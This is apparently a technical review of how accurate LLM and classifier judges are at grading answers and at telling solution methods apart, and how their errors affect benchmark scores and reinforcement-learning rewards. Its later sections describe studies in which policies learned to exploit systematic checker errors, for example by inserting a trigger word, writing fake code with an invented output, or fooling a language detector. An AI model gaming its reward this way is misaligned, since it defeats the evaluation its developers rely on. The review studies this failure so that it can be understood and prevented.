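The appendix also reports an AUC of 0.81. This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen equivalent pair higher than a randomly chosen non-equivalent pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but accuracy and F1 do, and Zhang and colleagues mention choosing a suitable one. If they chose it on the same 100 pairs, the 79% figure is slightly inflated. They also picked DeBERTa over the other candidates by its AUC on this set, which could have the same effect.

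### Tests built from hard cases

Most answers are easy to grade, so an average over ordinary answers can hide a judge's weaknesses. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test called VerifierBench from the difficult ones. They collected over 1.3 million answers from more than 50 models, had three sizes of Qwen2.5 compare each with its reference, and discarded those on which all three gave the same verdict. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts, and the answers on which its verdicts agreed became training data. People labelled the remaining answers, and most of the valuable cases went into the test.

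The CompassVerifier paper reports that its own family of judges scored 85.0% with 3 billion parameters, 87.5% with 7 billion and 90.8% with 32 billion, averaged over four subject areas. xVerify, an earlier family of small judges trained to copy GPT-4o's verdicts, scored between 79.0% and 80.8%. Mathematics was the hardest area for all of them, with the largest CompassVerifier scoring 84.1% and the xVerify models 61.7–64.3%.

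The F1 scores help explain that gap. On mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify has an accuracy of 64.3% and an F1 of 42.6%. If "correct" is the positive class, it rightly accepted about 13 of every 100 answers and rightly rejected about 51. The same calculation for the largest CompassVerifier gives 33 and 51. The two judges are thus equally good at rejecting wrong answers, and almost all of the difference comes from accepting correct ones. Because xVerify accepted about 20 fewer correct answers per 100, at least 20 of its 36 errors must be false splits. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that adding training examples of the same formula written in different ways raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%.

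These scores are useful for ranking judges on contested answers, but they don't show how often a judge errs in normal use. The filter also distorts the ranking, because it removed every answer that the Qwen2.5 models agreed on, which makes those models look worse than they are. CompassVerifier learned from the same collection of answers that supplied the test, so the hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark from another team, gives a fairer comparison. There the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 88.1% and the xVerify of similar size 83.2%, which reduced CompassVerifier's lead from 6.7 points to 4.9. Using VerifyBench's own prompt lowered the largest CompassVerifier's score from 89.7% to 86.8%.

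A much smaller test gave a worse result for CFMatch, the judge trained on quiz rules. Li, Mondal and colleagues collected 371 answers from *Jeopardy!*, including many on which the show's first ruling was later overturned. CFMatch agreed with the final ruling on 36.4% of them, and exact match, which rejected every answer, agreed on 31.5%. Since 68.5% of the answers were correct, accepting every answer would have scored nearly twice as high as CFMatch. Li, Mondal and colleagues present the result as a success for CFMatch because it beat the other judges in the comparison when each question had a single reference answer.

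CFMatch accepted 43.1% of the 371 answers, which is enough to calculate all four counts. It accepted 89 of the 254 correct answers and 71 of the 117 incorrect ones, so it was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and kappa is about −0.21. The answers are unusual because many had misled a professional host. A judge that relies on wording would tend to make the same mistakes, so this result is weak evidence of how CFMatch performs on ordinary questions.

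| Judge and test | Source of the labels | Size of the test | Accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING, mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 200 pairs | 89% | not stated |
| DARLING, open-ended prompts | people | 100 pairs | 78% | not stated |
| NoveltyBench judge | people | 100 pairs | 79% | 50–66%, from the F1 score |
| BERT matching | people | 5,831 examples | 89.7% | 54.7% |
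| CFMatch, *Jeopardy!* | the show's final rulings | 371 answers | 36.4% | 68.5% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, mathematics | Nemotron-Super-v1.5 | five benchmarks | 93.9% | 60–85%, inferred for each benchmark |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters, VerifierBench | people | four subject areas | 90.8% | roughly 60% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters, VerifierBench | people | four subject areas | 80.8% | roughly 60% |

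### Test pairs that share a problem with the training pairs

All these figures are for test pairs assumed to be new to the judge, but a pair can be new even if both of its solutions appeared in training. Suppose that eight models each solve a problem, giving 28 pairs, and the builders hold out a random tenth of all pairs for testing. For a test pair A and B, the training data almost certainly include labels comparing each of them with at least one of the other six solutions, say C. If both match C, then A and B should match. If only one does, they should differ. If neither does, these labels don't determine the answer. A judge that had memorised which training solutions belong together could therefore label many of the test pairs correctly without having learned to compare methods. This would not help during reinforcement learning, where every solution is new.

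A judge can also benefit without memorising whole solutions. For example, it might learn that on one particular geometry problem, any solution that mentions coordinates belongs to one group. This helps with other pairs from that problem, but perhaps not with pairs from other problems.

The remedy is to assign whole problems to training or testing before forming any pairs. Zhang and colleagues' data avoid the difficulty because each of the 1,100 pairs has its own prompt. Bulian and colleagues made sure their development and test sets share no source documents. Li and colleagues don't say whether they split their data by pair. If they did, the 89% probably overestimates agreement on new problems.

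The interval is also too narrow when several held-out pairs come from the same problem, even if that problem is absent from the training data. A judge that misunderstands a problem is likely to get several of its pairs wrong, so ten pairs from one problem give less information than ten from different problems. Suppose the 200 pairs came from 20 problems, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same problem. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 200 pairs would give as much information as about 71 independent pairs, and the interval would widen to 80–94%.

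The same applies to the AIME figures for BERT-as-a-Judge, which cover over a thousand answers from 36 models but only 30 problems. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) deals with this by splitting the data by prompt and keeping all items with the same prompt together when resampling to compute intervals.

### New questions, new models and a changing policy

Even a careful split by problem tests the judge only on the kind of data it was trained on. When Bulian and colleagues tried BERT matching on answers from three systems that had supplied none of its training data, its accuracy stayed between 88.8% and 90.7%. On 300 answers to open-domain questions, which come without a source passage, it agreed with their assessment 87% of the time. But when Li, Mondal and colleagues tested it on 1,688 answers from ROPES, a dataset about cause and effect, it disagreed with their labels on 702, an accuracy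 of 58%. Simple word overlap, with a threshold of 0.5, disagreed on only 51.

The drop from 90% to 58% came from a change in the questions. On ROPES, BERT matching confused "Wednesday" with "Thursday". It also confused opposites such as "more" and "less", and ROPES answers are often one of two opposites. The original test of 5,831 examples did not reveal this problem, despite its narrow interval. Li, Mondal and colleagues later added the ROPES answers to CFMatch's training data, so ROPES can't be used to test whether CFMatch solved the problem.

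BERT-as-a-Judge generalized better. On benchmarks left out of its training, its accuracy ranged from 88.2% on two reading-comprehension datasets to 98.6% on multiple-choice questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also retrained it without the answers of particular models and tested it on those models' answers. Accuracy usually fell by less than a percentage point, but it fell by three points on one small model's reading-comprehension answers. It rose by five on another model's mathematics answers, so changes of a few points between training runs may be noise. The format of the training answers made more difference. On free-form reading-comprehension answers, a judge trained on answers that ended with a fixed "Final answer" line scored 84.3%, while one trained on free-form answers scored 91.6%. The two were nearly equal in mathematics.

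Nandakishore's results are less encouraging, although they concern a judge that picks the better of two answers. Nandakishore trained new decision layers on 10,000 labelled pairs and left the judge's embedding model unchanged. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source rose from 62.3% to 76.4%. On four public benchmarks of paired answers, the retrained judge scored between 52% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Training raised accuracy by at most six points on these benchmarks and lowered it on one.

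For DARLING, the closest thing to a new model is Qwen3-14B-Base. Li and colleagues train it with the mathematics judge, but it isn't one of the eight models whose solutions the judge learned from. They don't report the judge's accuracy on its solutions separately. It belongs to the same family as several of the eight, and the experiments with short answers suggest that switching to a related model wouldn't by itself lower the judge's accuracy much. Those experiments don't show whether this also holds for solutions thousands of words long.

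Changes in the policy during training are harder to dismiss, because they can lower accuracy even if the judge's error rate on each kind of pair stays the same. In the 85% row of the kappa table, if the larger class is "different", the judge correctly labels 63% of equivalent pairs and 94% of different ones. If the policy then starts using one method so often that 60% of the pairs in a group of rollouts are equivalent, the judge's accuracy falls from 89% to about 75%. With evenly balanced labels and equal error rates, it would have stayed at 89%. A diversity reward is meant to keep the policy from converging on one method, but it depends on the judge's labels to detect that convergence. Repeating the test on fresh rollouts at several points in training, with new labels from the oracle, would measure the drop directly.

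## Comparison of oracles and judges with human raters

The accuracy figures for DARLING's mathematics judge assume that the oracle's labels are correct. Testing those labels requires people to judge the same pairs. The test is limited by how often people agree with each other, because an oracle cannot match both raters when they disagree about a pair.

### How often people agree

Human raters mostly agree when they judge short factual answers. Bulian and colleagues collected more than one rating, usually three, for 2,503 of their examples. The raters were unanimous on over 88% of these examples, and two random ratings of the same example matched 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows any number of raters, was 0.84. BERT matching's accuracy of 89.7% is nearly as high as the 92% agreement between two raters. The comparison is rough because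 only one of the three question-answering systems had its answers rated more than once.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had human coders group solutions to 80 American competition problems by overall strategy. The solutions came from Art of Problem Solving, a website for mathematics students. Two pairs of coders first worked independently on 30 of the problems, and their agreement was 93.3%, with a kappa of 0.865.

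The 93.3% figure probably overstates how well people agree about strategies. The coders named the strategies in their own words, so the researchers first matched each coder's strategies to six temporary slots per problem. They then counted how often both coders had filled a slot or both had left it empty. The matching may have resolved some disagreements about where one strategy ends and another begins, and the figure would not include those.

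Empty slots also raise the figure. The 80 problems average 2.71 strategies each, so both coders probably left more than half of the 180 slots empty. The reported kappa supports this estimate. If the two coders filled about the same number of slots, they both filled the same 74 or so, both left about 94 empty, and disagreed on 12. Of the 86 slots that at least one coder filled, both filled 86%.

Yang and colleagues then had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash, assign 924 machine-written solutions to the families. The models gave the same label to 85.4% of them. People checked 261 of the solutions on which the models agreed, which should have been the easier cases, and chose the same family as the models for only 84.7% of them (kappa 0.793).

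A verdict on a pair of solutions depends on two such assignments. If the errors were independent, both assignments would match the human ones for about 72% of pairs. Agreement on "same" or "different" would be higher, because a solution assigned to the wrong family is often still in a different family from its partner.

### Large models and small classifiers on open-ended responses

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-mini on the same 100 human-labelled pairs of open-ended responses that they used to test their ModernBERT judge. Both models matched the human labels less often than the two small classifiers, which matched 78% and 79% of them. They prompted each large model to reason briefly, then answer whether the second response would give a reader substantially new or different information.

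The classifiers had a clear advantage because they had learned from 1,000 examples what these raters counted as a substantial difference, while the large models had to guess this from the prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that small classifiers understand text better, and their lead might disappear on labels from other people.

The result still raises doubts about the mathematics judge, whose labels come from a large model that had not learned from any human verdicts on the task. That approach did worse in Li and colleagues' test. A classifier trained on such labels learns the oracle's estimate of the boundary between equivalent and non-equivalent answers.

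### A human test of "same approach"

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, ran a test much closer to DARLING's mathematics task. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way they set up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
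- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry

Lee and colleagues chose 20 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and four pairs of solutions to each. They kept only solutions with a correct answer and sound reasoning. All four pairs for a problem came from a single model, so differences in style between models couldn't reveal whether two solutions used the same approach. They selected the pairs so that half used the same approach, according to their own provisional labels, and half used different ones. Seventeen volunteers, graduate students with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, then judged the pairs without seeing those labels. Each pair received two independent verdicts.

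The two verdicts matched on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. With evenly balanced verdicts, chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is about 0.6, well below the figure for short answers. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. These percentages are consistent with 40 matches in 44 algebra pairs and 24 in the 36 others, and with counts this small, the size of the gap is uncertain.

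Agreement on ordinary rollouts could be even lower. Lee and colleagues had been able to sort these solutions into approaches themselves, and they had removed every solution with faulty reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a judge also has to compare solutions that go wrong halfway or never reach an answer.

Lee and colleagues decided the labels for the 16 disputed pairs themselves, then compared two language models' labels with the final ones. Both models scored 85%. The researchers also report the models' scores on the 64 undisputed pairs, so readers can work out the scores on the disputed pairs by subtraction.

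| Pairs | Number | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two raters agreed | 64 | 62 (97%) | 57 (89%) |
| The two raters disagreed | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 (69%) |
| All | 80 | 68 (85%) | 68 (85%) |

GPT-5.2 made almost no mistakes on pairs where people agreed. On the disputed pairs, guessing would get about eight right, and neither model's score is far enough from eight to rule out guessing. The overall 85% therefore combines very good accuracy on clear pairs with roughly chance accuracy on disputed ones. It is also uncertain because the sample is small, with a 95% interval that would run from 76% to 91% even if all 80 pairs were independent.

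Lee and colleagues call the models' 85% agreement with the final labels comparable to the 80% agreement between raters, but an average rater agreed with the final labels on 90% of pairs. Raters agreed with each other on 64 of the 80 pairs. On each of the 16 disputed pairs, one of the two raters must have given the verdict that the researchers eventually chose, so an average rater matched the final labels on 64 + 8 = 72 pairs. This comparison favors the raters, because their own verdicts fixed the labels of the undisputed pairs.

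In early trials, a simple request to group solutions by approach produced too many groups. The judge would put solutions with the same idea in different groups because their notation or formatting differed, or because only one included a check of the answer. The final prompt, which Lee and colleagues developed on a separate set of pairs, tells the judge to ignore such differences and to merge solutions when in doubt. The volunteers received the three criteria but not the rule about merging, so some of the disagreement between models and people may come from this difference in instructions.

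DARLING's oracle prompt has no rule about merging either. If Llama-3.3-70B splits solutions as readily as the judge did in those early trials, people would consider many of the pairs it labels "different" to be the same.

### How surface measures compare

Lee and colleagues used the human labels to check two measures of difference that take little compute. One counts the two-word sequences that two solutions share, and the other is the cosine distance between their embeddings. Both measures sometimes rated similar solutions as different and different solutions as similar. In one example, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic but handle the algebra differently, while a third uses another method in similar notation. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the pair with different methods.

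The researchers trace these errors to two causes. The first is that, whatever their method, solutions to the same problem share a lot of material, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. When the researchers split the problems by how much wording the correct solutions shared, both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on the half with more overlap.

Rewording is the other cause. Lee and colleagues generated paraphrases that kept the approach but changed local wording or notation, such as writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0. These small changes put solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches were. Changing the whole layout as well made little further difference.

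In a larger test, GPT-5.2 grouped solutions from three base models by approach. The test was how often each measure gave the higher score to the set of solutions with more approaches. The measures did well when one set used a single approach and the other used two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. GPT-5.2 matches people on about 85% of pairs, so some of the apparent errors may be its own. These are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the same measures also failed against the human labels.

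In a similar test on single pairs, cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three base models. The embeddings came from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger version of the model that DARLING's mathematics judge is built on. Much of that judge's accuracy must therefore come from fine-tuning on the oracle's labels. The fine-tuning may well have taught the judge to ignore shared material and rewording, but Li and colleagues don't report a test with paraphrases.

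### A check on final answers

Llama-3.3-70B, which labelled DARLING's mathematics pairs, has been compared with human raters in mathematics, but on grading solutions rather than labelling pairs. *IRIS* (Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade solutions to school-level problems in English, Hindi and Marathi. On 300 randomly chosen outputs, the kappa between its verdicts and human ones was 0.795, which corresponds to about 90% agreement if half the outputs were correct, and more if the split was less even.

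The model was prompted to find the final numerical answer in each of two solutions and judge whether the answers were equal. Two correct solutions to the same problem always have equal answers, so the right reply for them is always "equal", even if their methods differ. A model could get every case right by reading only the last line of each solution. To compare methods, it has to follow both arguments and decide which differences matter. Lee and colleagues' volunteers disagreed about that on a third of the geometry pairs. The kappa of 0.795 therefore provides almost no evidence of how well Llama-3.3-70B recognises methods.

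Li and colleagues report no comparison of their mathematics labels with human verdicts. Hu and colleagues had people match a model's solutions to known human methods on 20 competition problems to measure how many methods their trained policy could find. They don't report how often their judge agreed with the manual matching.

A first check of DARLING's oracle would take little effort, because Lee and colleagues have published their data and anyone could run Llama-3.3-70B on the 80 pairs with DARLING's prompt. A poor score would be hard to interpret, though, because the volunteers and the oracle had different instructions about what counts as different.

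### Different instructions, different boundaries

| Instructions | Differences that count | Differences to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | methods, key reasoning steps, underlying concepts, and intermediate steps crucial to the solution | none listed |
| Hu and colleagues | only completely distinct overall strategies | sub-steps and details of implementation |
| Lee and colleagues, for the models | tools, structures or viewpoints that clearly change the main argument | notation, order of steps, amount of detail, checks and equivalent reformulations |
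| Yang and colleagues | the decisive step that gives the argument its structure | algebraic manipulation, order of calculation and style of explanation |

The clearest conflict is between Li and colleagues' instructions and Hu and colleagues'. Suppose eight rollouts share a general approach but each handles a crucial intermediate step differently. Two judges could each match their own oracle's held-out labels with 100% accuracy and still score these rollouts differently. The judge that matches Li and colleagues' oracle could call every pair different, which gives each rollout the maximum diversity of 1 under DARLING's formula, while the judge that matches Hu and colleagues' would put all eight in one group, which gives each a diversity of 0.

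One of Yang and colleagues' problems shows how different two solutions in the same family can be. The task is to count the different towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, which gives 1,260 towers. Another splits the towers by the colour of the unused cube and adds 280, 420 and 560. One solution by GPT-5.4 starts from all 6,561 ways to colour eight positions in three colours, then subtracts the towers with too many cubes of one colour and corrects for double counting. In Yang and colleagues' coding, this solution belongs to the same family as the sum of three cases. The two share almost no calculations before the final answer, so DARLING's oracle would very probably classify them as different.

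Lee and colleagues' prompt can also make finer distinctions between strategies than Hu and colleagues'. For example, it counts slope as a ratio and slope as the tangent of an angle as two viewpoints, and therefore two approaches. A judge told to separate only completely distinct strategies could easily treat that difference as a detail. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) also rewards a policy for using varied reasoning strategies, and uses a language model to group the responses. Strategy counts from two such projects aren't comparable unless both use the same threshold for calling strategies different.

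Two equally accurate judges can disagree even when given the same instructions. On Lee and colleagues' 80 pairs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each made 12 errors, but the table above shows that their errors were distributed differently. The two models must have given opposite verdicts on at least 10 pairs, and may have done so on as many as 24.

Such disagreements can change which training method appears to preserve the most variety. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude to estimate how many approaches appear among 16 correct solutions from different versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Both estimates were highest for the version without reinforcement learning. Among the four trained versions, the one rewarded for varied equations had the highest estimate under GPT-5.2, at 1.88 approaches, and the lowest under Claude, at 1.71. The estimates for these four versions spanned a range of 0.37 under GPT-5.2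 and only 0.08 under Claude.

### From judge to oracle to people

DARLING's mathematics judge matches its oracle on 89% of pairs, but how often it matches people also depends on the oracle. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge matches the oracle, and *b* the share on which the oracle matches people. There are only two possible verdicts, so the judge matches people when both comparisons agree, and also when both disagree, because the judge has then reversed a wrong label. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge matches people on a share of

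$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the pairs. Nobody has measured *b* for this oracle. Suppose it is 80%, somewhat lower than the 85% that Lee and colleagues found for two newer models with a carefully developed prompt. The judge then matches people on 0.712 + 0.022, or about 73% of pairs.

If the two sets of disagreements are not independent, the judge could match people on anywhere from 69% to 91% of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, the judge disagrees with the oracle on 11, and the oracle disagrees with people on 20. If all 11 are among those 20, the judge corrects 11 of the oracle's mistakes and repeats the other 9, so it matches people on 91 pairs. If none of them are, the judge repeats all 20 mistakes and adds 11 of its own, so it matches people on 69.

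| Oracle matches people | Judge matches people: lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59% | 66% | 81% |
| 80% | 69% | 73% | 91% |
| 85% | 74% | 77% | 96% |
| 90% | 79% | 81% | 99% |

Over the 84–93% interval for the judge's held-out accuracy, the figure of 73% would move between 70% and 76%.

The true value depends on why the oracle makes mistakes. Some of its errors may be close to random, as when it labels similar borderline pairs inconsistently. A classifier can't learn a rule that reproduces random errors, so it may settle on the more common verdict for that kind of pair and correct some of the errors. Suppose that 40 of the 100 pairs are borderline, that the oracle gets half of these right, and that the judge's 11 disagreements with the oracle all fall among them at random. The judge then corrects about as many labels as it spoils, so it matches people on about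 80% of pairs, as the oracle does.

A consistent bias has the opposite effect. If the oracle regularly labels two solutions as different because of an intermediate step that people would ignore, the classifier can learn that rule and repeat the mistake on new pairs, which moves the result towards 69%. DARLING's one-sided prompt makes this error likely. More training labels from the same oracle would not help, because they would contain the same bias.

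DARLING's judge of open-ended responses agrees with people on 78% of pairs. Its mathematics judge has a higher reported accuracy, but that figure measures agreement with the oracle. If the oracle matches people on 80% of pairs and the errors are independent, the mathematics judge would agree with people on about 73% of pairs, less often than the open-ended judge.

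## Theory of how a judge's errors change a score and a reward

A benchmark score or a reward averages many of a judge's verdicts. If the judge errs at fixed rates, simple algebra gives the effect on that average. Let *s* be the false split rate, the share of equivalent pairs that the judge calls different, and let *m* be the false match rate, the share of different pairs that it calls equivalent. Suppose that a share *D* of all pairs really differ. The judge correctly calls (1 − *m*)*D* of the pairs different and adds *s*(1 − *D*) false splits, so on average it reports

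$$\hat D = (1-m)D + s(1-D) = s + (1-s-m)\,D$$

The errors raise the bottom of the scale from 0 to *s* and multiply differences between scores by 1 − *s* − *m*. Statisticians call this factor *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative for a judge that does worse than chance.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine *J*. DARLING's mathematics judge has an accuracy of 89%. If the labels were evenly balanced and the two error rates equal, *s* and *m* would both be 0.11 and *J* would be 0.78. If 85% of the pairs were different and the judge also labelled 85% as different, *s* would be about 0.37, *m* about 0.06 and *J* about 0.57. For eight solutions that all use one method, the true diversity is 0, but the judge's average score would be 0.11 in the first case and 0.37 in the second.

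### Benchmark scores and changes of rank

The same algebra applies to grading. If a model's true accuracy is θ, a judge that compares its answers with references reports, on average,

$$p = m + (1-s-m)\,\theta$$

where *m* is now the share of wrong answers that it accepts and *s* the share of correct answers that it rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true accuracy, θ = (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *s* − *m*), and credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. An illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1. At those rates, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

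If the judge has the same error rates for two models and *J* is positive, the better model scores higher on average, by *J* times its true lead in accuracy. But models write differently, so the judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose model A is right on 60% of questions and model B on 55%, and the judge accepts 5% of each model's wrong answers. A often uses unusual notation, so the judge rejects 20% of its correct answers but only 5% of B's. A then scores 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 50%, while B scores 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.55 = 54.5%.

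*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind. Two language models judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics, its raw scores put one model 4.6 points behind the other when that model was actually 0.3 points ahead.

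Correcting the scores can make them worse if the error rates come from the wrong model. The correction divides by *J*, which magnifies any mistake in those rates when *J* is small. When *J* is 0.09, a one-point mistake in *m* shifts the estimated accuracy of a model that is right half the time by five or six points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave the weaker one a confident lead.

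### Youden's J and the direction of learning

When a judge's verdict is the reward, a correct response earns 1 with probability 1 − *s* and a wrong one earns 1 with probability *m*. The difference between those probabilities is again *J*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation σ. On average, a correct response's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by *J*/σ. If *p* is the probability that the policy gives a wrong solution to a prompt, then in the simplest version of their model

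$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. Wrong solutions die out when *J* is positive and take over when it is negative. When *J* is zero, the policy drifts.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with eight rollouts per prompt. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts and measured accuracy on new problems after 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

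| False match rate | False split rate | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted. The two rows with *J* = 0.3 show that false matches did more harm than false splits. A likely reason is that the policy was usually wrong at first, so a judge with a 70% false match rate rewarded most of each group and a correct program hardly stood out. If every problem had a 12.8% chance of success, a correct response's average advantage over a wrong one in a group of eight would be about 0.60 with the false matches and 0.75 with the false splits.

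Rad and colleagues predict that while *J* is positive, noise should slow learning without changing the final accuracy, which they call "rate, not fate". The experiment can't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The prediction also assumes that nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. Many training setups include a penalty that does, and with that penalty their equations give a final accuracy that depends on *J*.

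Their model also predicts that GRPO reduces the variety of solutions even with a perfect judge. If several methods are correct, GRPO converges on the one that was most probable at the start.

### Errors in a group of eight

At 89% accuracy, about three of the 28 pairwise verdicts on a group of eight rollouts are wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 28 are right is 0.89²⁸, or about 4%. This chance is about 1% at 84% accuracy and 13% at 93%, the ends of the judge's confidence interval. Each rollout appears in seven pairs, and at 89% accuracy the chance that all seven verdicts are right is 44%.

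Three errors do little harm if the true differences are large. If seven solutions share a method and the eighth uses another, with *s* = *m* = 0.11, the eighth has an expected diversity of 0.89 and each of the others has 0.22. The typical random error in each score is about 0.12, so the eighth will nearly always score highest.

If all eight share a method, every true diversity is zero and any differences between the scores are errors. Training then favours whichever correct solution the judge most often wrongly labelled as different from the others. Li and colleagues drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which helps by keeping these spurious differences from being magnified.

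However, the errors are probably not independent. One misunderstanding can affect many verdicts, as with held-out pairs from a single problem. The 28 pairs also contain only eight texts, so one solution with a confusing layout can make seven verdicts wrong.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found such clustering in the errors that rule-based checkers made on 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight verdicts carry about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots.

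Xin warns that some problems may produce more errors than others, which would make errors correlated across the whole dataset even if the errors on any one problem were independent. Pairwise verdicts on methods could also behave differently from these grading checks.

If the judge's errors cluster on certain problems, the average is still three errors per group, but the errors are spread less evenly. Suppose the judge is wrong on 45% of pairs for a fifth of the problems and on 2.5% for the rest, which still averages 11%. It then gets all 28 verdicts right in about 39% of groups, but averages nearly 13 errors per group on the problems with the 45% error rate. More rollouts on those problems would not help much if the judge kept making the same mistake.

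### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

The results for *J* assume that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct. Consider two judges that each accept 2% of the wrong answers in a held-out test. One accepts them at random, and the other accepts every wrong answer that contains a particular phrase, which appears in 2% of them. If they also treat correct answers alike, they have the same accuracy and the same *J* on that test. During training, the first judge continues to accept 2% of wrong answers, but the second will accept all of them once the policy has learned to use the phrase every time.

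In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. With the error-free checker, their policies went from about 20% correct to 90%. Random errors delayed learning but usually had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting every correct answer written in English also only delayed learning, because one policy learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector.

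False matches triggered by a particular word were much more damaging. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean checker.

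To explain the contrast, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as the average advantage that responses containing it would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. Among the many three-token triggers they tried, common ones with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common ones with a positive value tended to cause a plateau. Rare ones with a negative value mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

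A checker with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate policy. One of the checkers Egashira and colleagues used accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true value, and policy accuracy reached a plateau. When they removed half of that range, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. A plausible reason is that the reward now favoured consistently overestimating or underestimating.

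*J* doesn't work as a forecast here because the policy changes it. In the run with the two-sided range, the false match rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, which left *J* near zero. Rad and colleagues allow for rates that change over time, but their equation doesn't predict how a policy will change them. Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory for errors that a policy can trigger under group-relative training.

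Some systematic errors have turned out to be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined incomplete test suites for programs, which accept certain wrong solutions but still have a positive *J*. The share of those solutions did not grow during training in any of three model families. Predicting the effect of a judge's errors requires knowing which responses cause them and how easily the policy can produce those responses, and a figure such as 89% on 200 pairs gives neither.

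### Which error earns a reward

The error that a policy would benefit from depends on the reward.

| Reward | False match | False split |
|---|---|---|
| For matching a reference answer | a wrong response earns the reward | a correct response loses it |
| For differing from other responses | a new method earns too little | a repeated method earns too much |

A policy can gain from a reference-based reward by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts. It can also gain from a diversity reward by making small changes that the judge counts as a new method. The best threshold for calling two texts equivalent therefore depends on the use, with a strict threshold safer for grading and a lenient one safer for rewarding diversity.

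DARLING, by Li and colleagues, scales the diversity score to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a quality reward. For mathematics, quality is 1 if a rule-based checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. If the scaling leaves the score unchanged, a correct solution with true diversity Div receives an average reward of *s* + *J* × Div, and a solution that the checker rejects receives 0. Random false splits therefore give the policy a small reward for repeating a correct method.

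False splits that the policy can trigger could increase its reward much more. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time with its usual method and 40% of the time with a new one, and the other seven rollouts use the usual method. Ignoring false matches, the new method gets an average reward of 0.4. Rewording the usual method gets 0.9 times the false split rate for such rewordings, which is higher once that rate exceeds 44%. A new layout is also likely to be easier to find than a new method.

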